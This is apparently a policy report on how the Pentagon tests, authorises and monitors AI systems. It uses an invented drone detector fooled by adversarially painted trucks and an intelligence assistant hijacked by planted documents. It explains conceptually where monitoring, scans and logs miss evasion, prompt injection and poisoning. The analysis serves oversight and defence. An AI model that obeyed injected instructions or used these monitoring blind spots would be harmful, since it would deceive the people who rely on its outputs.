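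Many programmes never go to the office for review. According to Military Times, the office's list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, exceptions need the director's approval only if the system is on the list. If the army bought the vehicle detector by the fast route and left out the evasion test, it might not need agreement from anyone outside the service.

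The number of red teams that can attack AI is unknown. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's latest annual report, calls for more cyber red teams and for existing ones to be fully staffed and trained, but does not give the number of existing teams or the number needed. It also calls for expertise in AI-based methods of cyber attack and defence, but people who can use AI to break into a network may have no experience of fooling an image model. For AI-enabled systems, the chapter calls for staff who know software integration and data analysis.

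One of the office's requests is for test ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy air defence vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that their crews typically use. A red team could paint adversarial patterns on these replicas at little extra cost.

The demand for testing is easier to measure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people or facilities to evaluate them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for overseeing the ethical and responsible use of AI had three of its ten posts filled in February.

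Section 1507 of the FY2026 NDAA partly protects some existing cyber red teams from elimination. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, a law firm's note on the bill, describes these teams as NSA-certified. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the section mentions no minimum size and no duty to learn how to attack AI. A protected team could therefore be excellent at breaking into networks but unable to test an AI system such as a vehicle detector.

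### The argument over the cut

Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. According to the order, these functions made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth also said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster". That November, he said more generally, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

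This argument has some merit. Waiting two years for a perfect detector leaves a unit with no detector in the meantime, and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. The services also still run their own operational tests.

Members of the House and Senate armed services committees replied in August 2026, in a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026). They wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cut, and asked for the studies behind the staffing figure and the claimed saving. They also cited section 904 of the FY2026 NDAA, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. They argued that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon isn't meeting that requirement.

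The same letter objects to the removal of the office's annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called the removal a proactive measure for operational security. POGO, a government watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site on 17 August, but without links, and has posted copies. The reports were unclassified, so the security argument is hard to accept without more detail.

Hegseth's argument for accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations is weaker for adversarial attacks than for ordinary faults. If early fielding exposes an ordinary fault, such as a detector that struggles in fog, the troops will probably notice and report it. But an opponent who finds a pattern that hides trucks has good reason to keep it secret until an important operation. Skipping the evasion test saves time in acquisition but moves the risk into operations.

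The critics' case is also incomplete, because restoring all 126 posts would bring back the office of early 2025, which said in its own annual report that it had too little expertise in AI. An office of 45 that included five people who knew how to attack a model might test the vehicle detector better than an office of 126 without anyone who had that skill.

### What automated red teams can take over

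AI agents can already do part of a red team's work. At an hour each, the 570 or so attempts in the earlier pass-mark example would take one person about 14 working weeks. Agents could make them overnight and repeat them after every update, which matters because the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such agents are more capable than a weak human attacker.

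DoD Manual 5000.101 encourages some of this by requiring testers to automate as much as possible, including security testing. But it doesn't mention using AI to play the attacker, and because it excludes generative AI, it doesn't apply to the assistant, where automation would help most.

People can still find attacks that software misses, as they did in the 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Software agents have improved since, so the gap may have narrowed. An agency can check this for its own system by giving people and software the same budget and comparing the attacks they find.

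Software can design patterns to fool the vehicle detector and rank thousands of them in simulation. Testers still have to paint a real truck, park it in the mud and fly a drone over it, because simulation has led to the wrong choice of attack at least once. Software also can't establish what a tired analyst will do when the detector doesn't draw a box around a truck. Testing that requires real analysts who don't know which trucks carry the pattern.

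Automated testing still needs an independent tester. If the contractor supplies the attacking agents, chooses their budget and grades their results, thousands of failed attacks may be weak evidence that the system is secure. The August letter asks how DOT&E will measure its own performance if automation and AI take over some staff duties. DOT&E could have a human team attack a sample of the systems that the agents have passed, and publish how often the team succeeds.

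## Deciding whether to authorise the system

Test results go to an authorising official, who decides whether the vehicle detector may run. The official works mainly from a file of evidence that others have compiled. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which reached its second version on 14 July 2025, describes what the file should contain.

The guide adapts the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's process for approving information systems. A team rates how much harm would follow if the system leaked information, gave wrong information or stopped working. It then picks security controls to match those ratings and shows an assessor that they work. A control is a standard safeguard with a code, such as least privilege (AC-6), which gives people and programs only the access they need. NIST maintains the main catalogue of controls, and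 a government committee adapts it for national security systems.

### An authorisation for the host and a lighter review for the model

DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer that hosts it. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate. For the detector, this layer would be the drone's onboard computer and the ground station. The model needs only a cybersecurity assessment under a procedure called Assess Only, which DoD uses for technology below the level of a whole system.

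The process for the detector would go roughly like this.

1. The drone's system owner takes the onboard computer and ground station through the full framework.
2. Meanwhile, the detector's engineers and a cybersecurity team assess the model and collect evidence about it.
3. They add this evidence to the infrastructure's file.
4. A security control assessor reviews the combined file.
5. The authorising official authorises the system, authorises it with conditions, or refuses.

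The split is useful because several kinds of drone might use the same detector, and DoD wants models kept in a secure catalogue where other missions can find them. A second office can then reuse the first office's evidence if that evidence meets the security needs of the new use. Reuse works well for a check of the detector's code, which is the same on every drone, but less well for an evasion test. A pattern's effect depends on the drone's camera and height, so a trial at 60 metres is weak evidence about a drone at 3,000 metres.

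The split also means that the official may never make a separate decision about the model. If the drone is already authorised, adding the detector will typically not require a new authorisation. The cybersecurity team must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the official can insist on a new decision. But a team that looks only for software flaws would have no reason to mention painted trucks.

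### What the file would contain

The table shows the main evidence that DoD asks for, applied to the detector.

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (a list of components) | Which software libraries the detector uses | How the trained weights behave |
| Vulnerability scans | Whether a component has a known flaw | Weaknesses in what the model has learned |
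| Integrity checks | Whether anyone has altered the files since delivery | Whether the files were sound when they arrived |
| Code review | Errors in the software around the model | Errors that come from the weights |
| Acquisition source and training background | Who supplied the model and how they trained it | Poisoned pictures from a source that seemed reliable |
| Test results | Whatever the testers chose to measure | Attacks they didn't try |

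A vulnerability scanner compares software with a list of known flaws, such as the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). It might find that the detector uses an old version of a video library with a listed flaw that lets a corrupt file crash the detector. The engineers would then install the corrected version. DoD also has them retest the model afterwards, in case the fix has changed its behaviour.

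A scan of this kind can't find an adversarial patch, because the detector's weights have no faulty version number to look up. In the earlier laboratory example, the detector missed 190 of 950 trucks when it was attacked. A scanner would give it the same clean result as a detector that missed none.

The rules for acting on the results differ too. Engineers must keep working on a scan finding rated high or critical until they fix it. If they can't do so before deployment, the official must either refuse to authorise the system or justify authorising it in a plan of action and milestones, a document that tracks known weaknesses until they are resolved. An attack success rate of 20 per cent has no severity rating, so it doesn't trigger this procedure automatically.

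Evidence about evasion would have to come from the last row of the table. DoD says teams must test a model rigorously and show that its performance is within accepted parameters. In its advice on acquiring AI, it adds that testing in an "operationally representative contested" or simulated environment is needed to make sure defences work. A reviewer could cite that sentence to ask for a trial with painted trucks, but a programme office could also satisfy it by flying the drone near a jammer. The guide refers readers to DoD Instruction 5000.89 and the test guidebooks for testing details.

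### From MITRE's catalogue to standard controls

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. It draws on attacks observed in the real world and on demonstrations by red teams. Appendix B of the tailoring guide takes its threats largely from ATLAS and recommends controls against them.

Appendix B groups threats and controls by phase of a system's life and does not match each attack to a defence. The tables for systems in use list 23 threats, including evasion, and about 120 controls. Officials have to work out for themselves which of these controls should stop an attack such as a truck painted to evade detection. The next table matches evasion and poisoning to the controls that seem most relevant.

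| Control | Poisoned training pictures | A painted truck |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and supplier reviews (SR-4, SR-6) | Help trace the pictures and the public network to their sources | No direct effect |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Makes it harder for an intruder or insider to alter the data | Helps keep the weights from the attacker |
| Approval of changes by two people (CM-5(4)) | Makes it harder for one insider to alter the data | No direct effect |
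| Integrity checks (SI-7) | Reveal later changes, but not pictures that someone poisoned before collection | No effect, because the attacker changes nothing in the system |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Not among the development controls | Little effect, because the camera still sends a valid video frame |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | May reveal tampering during training | May miss the attack, because a truck without a box looks like an empty road |
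| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Could include an attempt to plant bad data | Could include an evasion test |

Standard controls are fairly well suited to countering poisoning because the poisoner usually has to get something into the supply chain or the training system, where DoD and its contractors can keep records and restrict access. But DoD acknowledges that the weaknesses left by poisoned data may not be easy to detect. It tells teams to use the AI scanning tools in one of its online portals, but doesn't specify whether these tools search for backdoors.

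Evasion takes place outside the system, so a truck crew attempting it needs no password and leaves no trace in a log. Unlike section 1512 of the NDAA, the guide names evasion, but most of the controls it recommends protect computers from intruders.

Penetration testing is the most promising exception. Appendix B recommends it for models as well as infrastructure, so an official could ask testers to attack the detector. However, the appendix lists it only among the controls for development, where the listed threats include poisoning but not evasion. Evasion is listed as a threat to systems in use, but penetration testing isn't among the controls for them. A team could therefore report that it had done a penetration test after trying to break into the training servers, without testing the detector on altered pictures.

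ATLAS itself includes a more direct defence called "Model Hardening", which means making a model resist adversarial inputs through methods such as adversarial training. It appears in *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of ATLAS's defences kept by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg. The tailoring guide tells teams to harden their models but doesn't mention adversarial training. The standard catalogue of controls predates most concern about adversarial attacks and has no obvious place for a change to how a model learns.

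MITRE has also updated the catalogue since the guide was published. The data file for *ATLAS* (2020) had reached version 2026.07 a year after DoD published its appendix. DoD refers readers to the ATLAS website for fuller descriptions, and an assessor should start there.

### How far the guide binds anyone

DoD describes the content as "tailoring guidance and best practices". The military services and defence agencies may choose how to meet the underlying requirements, and they select the controls they consider appropriate and feasible. But every system must have a valid authorisation before it begins operating. The programme office must also record departures from the normal controls in its security plan, so an official can see what the team left out. That record won't show a missing evasion test, because the test isn't required and omitting it doesn't count as a departure.

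The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although DoD advises organisations to use it when they upgrade a system and in their yearly review of controls. If the army fielded the detector in 2024, its file could lack most of the evidence described here. An assessor should therefore check the date of the authorisation as well as its existence.

According to the guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. This makes sense for ordinary accuracy, because a network security specialist has no special knowledge of how many missed trucks an artillery unit can tolerate. But a successful evasion attack is both a security failure and a performance failure, so the security team may leave it to the people who measure accuracy, and they may test only trucks that haven't been painted to fool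 the model. The guide could settle who is responsible by making test results under attack part of the security decision.

DoD also says there is currently "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough. It asks engineers to agree with the official on the evidence a model needs to move from each stage to the next. A travel-booking tool shouldn't need as much evidence as a targeting aid. But each organisation also sets its own tolerance for risk, so two officials who both follow the guide could reach opposite decisions about the same detector from the same evidence.

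The guide is less helpful for the intelligence assistant. If the assistant works with sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence under the strictest access rules, the guide refers the system's owners to other Pentagon and intelligence community policies.

### The case for using the existing process

The existing process lets a named person refuse authorisation. A separate approval process for AI would need new staff and perhaps new legislation, and two officials might dispute who had the final say. The Pentagon already has authorising officials, assessors and a rule that no system may run without their approval. Federal law also makes agency heads responsible for protecting their systems, including those that contractors operate.

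Ordinary security controls also stop many of the easiest attacks. An opponent who can copy the detector's weights from a badly protected server doesn't have to build a substitute model. Someone who can log in to the ground station can raise the detector's cut-off so that it stops reporting trucks, without having to paint them. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security organisation, says that many attacks on a model's inputs become "dramatically easier" when the attacker can learn details of the model. Access controls, encryption and physical protection of a crashed drone make those details harder to obtain.

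OWASP allows for an exception when the attacker can use the same model or a similar one, and the public network that the detector is built on may be similar enough. Restricting access to the final weights would still make an attack harder, but only a test can establish by how much.

Whether existing staff can judge AI depends on their training. SAFE-AI, a framework from MITRE, warns that assessors who rely on criteria for traditional systems may miss important threats to AI. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported in November that the Pentagon would make AI a basic part of training for cybersecurity staff. It isn't clear how much of the training will cover attacks on models.

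Officials may also have less time for each file. Project Gatekeeper, the Army's faster route for accrediting vendors' software, went live just weeks after the Army announced it, according to Mitchell. Automated security testing could free people to look at harder questions, or it could make a clean scan seem sufficient.

On balance, the Pentagon was right to put AI through a process it already had. Access and provenance controls deal with real threats, and the file already has a place for test results. But the process lacks an instruction to record the result of an evasion test there, along with a limit the official can judge it against.

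### Whether newer frameworks supply a robustness criterion

A robustness criterion would state how often an attack of a given strength may succeed. Three other documents might have supplied one.

#### SAFE-AI

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links threats to controls more closely than DoD does. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, models and data, and lists relevant controls for each threat under each part. It also describes the risk that remains once those controls are in place, which the tailoring guide's tables do not. The paper is MITRE's work, not government policy.

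To counter evasion, they recommend monitoring accounts for unusual use, detecting unsanctioned information and validating inputs. All three controls apply to the software platform, not the model. They acknowledge that carefully crafted input is difficult to prevent, and give the example of tax forms that reach a model without a human checking them first. A person could inspect suspicious forms, but this would not work for video because an analyst cannot check every frame for adversarial paint before the model processes it.

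Adversarial patches fall under a separate heading, physical breaches, for which the only control is tamper resistance (SR-9). This protects the drone and its equipment, but it can't stop the crew from painting a pattern on its own truck. Kressel and colleagues also suggest establishing a baseline of normal behaviour so that operators can spot anomalies, which might help if a pattern produced strange outputs rather than just a missing detection box.

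They treat poisoning more thoroughly. Besides controls on data and suppliers, they propose comparing the model's answers with human-labelled test data, then tracing any unexpected errors to their source. They warn that the labelled data may be incomplete, and the comparison, like other accuracy tests, could miss a backdoor.

The most useful part of the framework for an authorising official may be the interview questions. Assessors are to ask how the owner evaluates the model's robustness against adversarial attacks. The suggested answer is that the owner does so regularly, with a blank for the methods. An owner could fill in "a public benchmark" or "a two-week white-box attack by an outside team", and the framework gives no basis for preferring the second. Elsewhere, Kressel and colleagues call for metrics that account for brittleness, but they don't propose any values.

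#### NIST's control overlays

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the control catalogue for one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. The detector is predictive AI in NIST's sense, although the outline's two worked examples are software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants.

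The outline comes closer to a robustness criterion than any of the other documents. Under the quality metrics control (SA-15(1)), an organisation can set benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types". NIST adds that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that misses the metrics they have set. For the detector, the metric might be that a specified attack causes it to miss no more than 5 per cent of trucks, in which case a detector that missed 20 per cent would not be deployed.

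The organisation chooses the number, however, and need not include resilience among its metrics. The phrase "known attack types" would also allow a test against a fixed list, which adaptive attackers have repeatedly shown to be a poor guide to resilience. Quality metrics are missing from the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which NIST assumes its readers already have, and from the Pentagon's Appendix B. A defence office that followed the Pentagon's tables would therefore not come across the one control to which NIST has attached a condition for deployment.

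The overlay is also unfinished. NIST planned to release a full draft by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text. The project was renamed in October, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Even a finished overlay would be voluntary, since NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The Pentagon could fairly easily make the quality metrics compulsory for its own systems, because its controls come from the same catalogue.

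#### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Department of War (2025) announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework on 24 September, about ten weeks after the tailoring guide came out. The department criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, which include automation, continuous monitoring and reuse of assessments.

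Some of this could help defend AI against attacks. The test phase includes "comprehensive validation and stress testing" before a system reaches full operating capability, and one principle calls for security assessments that account for real threats. An evasion trial would fit either description. But the announcement does not mention AI, and it gives no measure of how well a system must withstand stress. It also does not explain what happens to the tailoring guide the Pentagon wrote for the old framework.

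Automation may favour the evidence that is easiest to collect. Software can check every hour that the detector's files are intact and its libraries are up to date, and show the result on a dashboard, but it can't repeat a trial with painted trucks that often. If the Pentagon wants the official to see both kinds of evidence, someone will have to enter the trial's result, its date and the strength of the attack by hand.

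The table applies the four questions to these documents.

| Document | Attack named | Test required | Pass mark | Who decides after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring guide | Evasion, poisoning and others | Testing in general, with results in the file | None for attacks | The authorising official, who isn't responsible for model performance |
| SAFE-AI | Evasion, poisoning, patches, prompt injection and others | Assessors ask how the owner evaluates robustness | None | Left to the existing process |
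| NIST outline | Evasion, poisoning and others | Periodic reviews against chosen metrics | Each organisation sets its own | Not specified, but no deployment expected below the metrics |
| Risk Management Construct (announcement) | None | Validation and stress testing in general | None | Not specified |

### What an official can do with the present rules

An authorising official can act under DoD's guide without waiting for a better one. Under the guide, a system without adequate evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions, and its owners must record what is missing. The official could decide that a detector meant for battlefield use lacks adequate evidence until someone has tested it against adversarial attacks.

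The conditions might require analysts to watch the whole picture and not only the boxes the detector draws. They might also give the programme office 90 days to run an evasion trial like the one described earlier. The official would set the highest acceptable success rate for evasion before the trial began. If the result exceeded that rate, the official could keep the restriction or withdraw the authorisation.

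## Model updates, monitoring and incident reports after fielding

An authorisation covers the system described in the official's file, but that system soon changes. The contractor retrains the vehicle detector on new pictures, or the agency replaces the intelligence assistant's language model with a newer one. Researchers publish attacks that the testers had never heard of. Opponents also learn. A truck crew can compare the days when drones found it with the days when they didn't, and repaint the truck. The test report stays the same, so it describes the fielded system less accurately over time, even if everyone did their job properly.

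### A year in the life of the assistant

Suppose an official authorises the assistant in January, when it can search one archive and write summaries. Testers have made 570 independent attempts to mislead it with planted documents, and all of them failed, so it meets the limit of about 0.53 per cent worked out earlier.

| Month | What changes | Why the last test is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
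| March | The agency installs the supplier's new model | Nobody has attacked the new model in this system |
| June | Researchers publish a new kind of injection | The testers tried only older kinds |
| August | The agency installs another model and lets the assistant send messages | A successful injection could now leak a document as well as spoil a summary |
| November | The agency connects a second archive, which contains social media posts | An opponent can plant text much more cheaply |

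The new models may well resist attack better than the old one, as some recent models did against the earlier contest's injections. But the agency's result also depends on its own filters, instructions and tools, and a filter tuned to one model may work less well with the next.

A small test can give an early warning. If the March model's true attack success rate had risen to 2 per cent, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success with a probability of:

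1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The agency could run those attempts on the first day. If all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, so the agency could use the small test to block a bad update but would still need the full test.

### The 30-day rule

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of public release. President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI also urges speed. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

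In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed putting the 30-day target into law. Its draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the chief digital and AI officer set up a framework for deploying models "within 30 days after public availability". The draft makes this an objective, so a late deployment would not break the law. The target would apply to central platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as a general chatbot for all staff. It would not cover the vehicle detector, and it might not cover the assistant if the agency runs it as a separate application.

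The draft framework would include adversarial testing, supply chain checks and a register of each model's version history, performance and security status, and it would have to comply with existing test policy. But the only measurements it specifically requires are of how long the department takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model. The officer would report to Congress every year on progress towards the 30-day goal. An official who held back a weak model for another fortnight of test attacks would make that figure worse than if they had approved it on day 29.

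A web search found no published figure for how long a serious adversarial evaluation of a defence AI system takes. The earlier estimate was that one person would need 14 working weeks to make 570 attempts. At that rate, five people could finish in about 20 days, leaving ten days to set up the test, check the results and decide what to do. That is feasible for one model if the testers have access from the day of release and nothing goes wrong.

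Testing new models is harder for a whole department. If the eight frontier AI companies cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks together released 24 models a year, and each model took the full 30 days to test, the department would need two five-person teams working all year without a break. It would need more if several agencies used the same model with different archives and tools. Automated attackers could do much of this testing.

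There is a good case for the rule, because keeping an old model also carries risks. It may perform worse than an opponent's tools and be easier to hijack than its successor. An opponent can buy access to a commercial model on the day it comes out, so an agency that keeps the same model for two years gives a foreign intelligence service two years to practise attacking it. A long approval process could leave analysts using the more vulnerable version after a better one has been released.

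This is a good argument for starting tests early, but it doesn't justify skipping them. The agency could install a new model within 30 days for low-risk work, such as summarising public documents, and connect it to secret archives or messaging software only after a full adaptive test. It should also keep the previous version ready, so that analysts still have a model to use if the new one fails the test. If suppliers gave testers access before public release, the agency might be able to complete both steps within the 30 days.

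### What should trigger a new test

Under the DoD tailoring guide, a new model typically needs no new authorisation, but it "should" need one if the system's "risk posture" changes. The guide gives no test for when the risk has changed, so one official could reasonably treat a new language model as such a change, while another could decide that models from a trusted supplier are too similar to count.

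Under the guide, engineers should scan for software vulnerabilities whenever they add a model, and the cybersecurity team must review the security controls at least once a year. For the assistant, one annual review could come after two replacements, a new tool and a new archive. The guide also sensibly advises teams to define, before a model enters service, the conditions for retraining it. But re-testing is a separate decision, and a team that plans for retraining could still forget to plan for it.

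The Pentagon also wants to move towards continuous authorisation, in which a system keeps its approval as long as its owners monitor and defend it well enough. In July 2025 the department's technology offices were still working out the criteria for AI systems. Continuous authorisation would suit software that changes every few weeks, provided the evidence included the results of new test attacks as well as clean security scans.

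The House draft would require the revised Directive 3000.09 and related policies to include criteria and procedures for quickly fielding systems after "material changes" to software, models, data or the way units use them. That list covers most of the changes in the assistant's year, although the Pentagon would have to decide which changes are material. The list omits new kinds of attack, which can make a system less safe even when its software, model and data stay the same.

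Besides weapons, the revised policies would cover AI that supports or influences decisions about using force. They could apply to the assistant if its summaries helped to select targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls the extension to mission planning a "big change".

A workable trigger would list the events that require a new test and the minimum that testers must do after each. The table shows one possible version for the two invented systems.

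| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Repeat the full attack test with new attacks, after a quick screening test |
| New filter, instructions or detection cut-off | Attack the changed system with knowledge of the change |
| New tool, permission or source of documents | Revise the threat model, then test the attacks that the change makes possible |
| New camera, working height or region | Repeat the trial with painted trucks under the new conditions |
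| Published attack on a similar model | Try it within a fixed number of days |
| Suspected attack in the field | Restrict the system, preserve the records and try to reproduce the failure |
| None of these for a year | Test again with that year's attacks |

The rule should also name the official who decides whether an event has happened, and state what the system may do until the results arrive. Without an interim restriction, the old approval would remain in force, so the programme office would have little reason to hurry.

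After an update, testers should repeat some of the old tests as well as add new ones. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that developers who keep adjusting a military model for one setting can make it worse in others, including places that were in its training data. For example, if the contractor retrained the detector to resist painted trucks in the desert, it might miss ordinary trucks in a forest. The paper is a position paper on AI in weapons and did not test this effect in a fielded system, but the risk it describes is a good reason to repeat forest tests after an update for the desert.

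### What monitoring can detect

Pentagon policy requires monitoring, but the DoD guide allows an authorising official to accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if the official documents and justifies the decision. Monitoring can detect departures from a model's expected behaviour, hostile queries, and floods of junk data meant to influence the output. The guide warns that an opponent may also send material designed to make monitoring use more resources. An analyst who has investigated a thousand false alarms will probably give the next alarm less attention.

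These methods work best when an attack leaves something unusual in the records. If a planted document made the assistant try to send a message to an unknown address, software could block the message and alert someone. But if the document made it leave one unit out of a summary, the log would show a seemingly normal request and answer.

The detector has the same problem. Suppose it usually finds 40 trucks a day on a certain road, and an opponent starts hiding five of them each day. The average count drops to 35. If trucks pass independently of one another, a daily count of 40 typically varies by about √40, or 6, so nobody would notice the loss on any one day. Over 30 days the expected total drops from 1,200 to 1,050, while random variation is only about 35, which makes the change noticeable. But the opponent may also have sent some trucks by another road, and an analyst could easily settle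 for that explanation.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a similar concern that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways their operators can't detect. Drift usually has an innocent cause, such as a change of season, but a monitor that misses such drift is unlikely to detect a careful attack with the same symptoms.

People can check part of what the software misses. An analyst could watch randomly chosen stretches of video in which the detector drew no boxes, and another could compare a random sample of the assistant's summaries with the original documents. If one summary in 200 were false and the agency checked 100 a month, the chance of including at least one false summary would be:

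- in one month: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent
- in six months: 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Sampling works only if the analyst recognises a false summary when one appears in the sample. It can eventually expose a repeated attack, but it will probably miss one that corrupts a single summary just before an operation.

For each answer, the agency should also record which documents the model read and which version of the model wrote it. Engineers could then trace a false statement to a planted report and find every other summary that used the report, even if the monitor raised no alarm at the time.

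The tailoring guide doesn't set a monitoring frequency or a performance threshold for action. According to the guide, the Chief Digital and AI Officer and each system's owners will probably have to establish these. An assessor should therefore ask for the owners' threshold, when performance last crossed it, and what happened next.

### The House proposal for an incident programme

One unit may discover that a certain paint pattern hides trucks from a detector that another unit still relies on. Section 1501 of the House subcommittee's draft would create a central programme to share such discoveries. The law firm Wiley notes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme yet monitors AI incidents and vulnerabilities comprehensively.

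The programme would work like this.

1. *Report.* The defence secretary would require "prompt" reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities to a designated official. The draft gives no number of hours or days.
2. *Sort.* The official would decide whether each report needs a response across the department, from one programme or at local level.
3. *Respond.* For the first two groups, the official would coordinate measures such as fixes, new tests or limits on use.
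4. *Correct.* A department-wide case would also need a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that any measures in it were in place before operational use continued.
5. *Share.* The official would look for trends and issue alerts. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

The definitions are broad enough to cover adversarial attacks. Incidents include events in which an AI system materially degrades a mission's performance, in the real world or in an "operationally representative environment". A field trial in which painted trucks defeated the detector would therefore probably count, even though no enemy was involved. Near misses that could have caused significant harm count too. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that could materially affect the mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour, so a high attack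 success rate in the laboratory would qualify.

This would partly fill a gap in the existing rules, because a named official would receive the bad result and could restrict the system. However, the draft doesn't require anyone to run an attack test, so an office that never attacked its detector would have no vulnerability to report. It also doesn't set the attack success rate at which a weakness becomes material.

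Step 4 is also weak because someone must confirm only that the measures "have been implemented", which is easier than showing that they work. If the contractor retrained the detector on the pattern that had beaten it, the office could confirm that it had installed the new version and resume flights, even though a new pattern might beat that version the next day. The official could order a re-test under step 3, but the law should require one for adversarial attacks.

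It is unconfirmed whether the final defence bill keeps the proposed incident programme. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's was still the one from its armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme on automated tools for securing the data of AI systems and a section on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports. Section numbers often change as a bill moves through Congress, so the incident programme's inclusion can be checked by searching for "section 2224b" of title 10,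 the permanent provision that the draft would have created.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, that would put reporting duties on large suppliers. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

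| | House incident programme (May draft) | Banks-Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not fully specified, but troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could use a protected channel | Companies with AI deals of at least $100 million |
| What they report | Incidents, near misses and exploitable weaknesses | Security practices, access to weights, suspected attacks, evaded safeguards and worrying behaviour |
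| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for national security incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days for material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct |
| Later duties | A corrective plan for department-wide cases | Certification at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete |

The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are working to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needs to be able to see insider threats. Gillibrand said that the department is moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

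The 72-hour duty could matter in practice if someone stole the weights of the assistant's model, because a foreign service could use them to develop much stronger injections. The agency would want to know within days so that it could cut the assistant off from outside documents or switch models.

The seven-day reporting period starts only when a company discovers that a problem is *material*. A company could learn of a new injection attack in March, take until May to establish that it is material, and report it a week later without missing the deadline. The regulations could close this gap by requiring early notice of any attack that succeeds above a stated rate, with the full analysis to follow.

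The bill would probably not cover the vehicle detector, because its contractor is unlikely to have a $100 million AI deal. It might also be unclear how to value some larger deals. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies worth up to $200 million each, but it could spend much less. The 90-day certificate is also slow compared with the 30-day rule, since an agency could have used a new model for two months before the supplier next had to certify its information. The contract would therefore still have to require notice of a new version.

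There is no confirmation that either chamber has voted on the bill.

### Industry's objections

Wiley calls the House draft's definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that they cover undefined harms as well as cyber incidents. The objection has some merit. The NCSC considers language models inherently confusable, so nearly every assistant has an exploitable weakness. The public contest described earlier produced thousands of successful injections, and an office that received a separate report on each would soon stop reading them. The Pentagon could instead ask for one report on each type of attack, with its success rate and the access the attacker needed.

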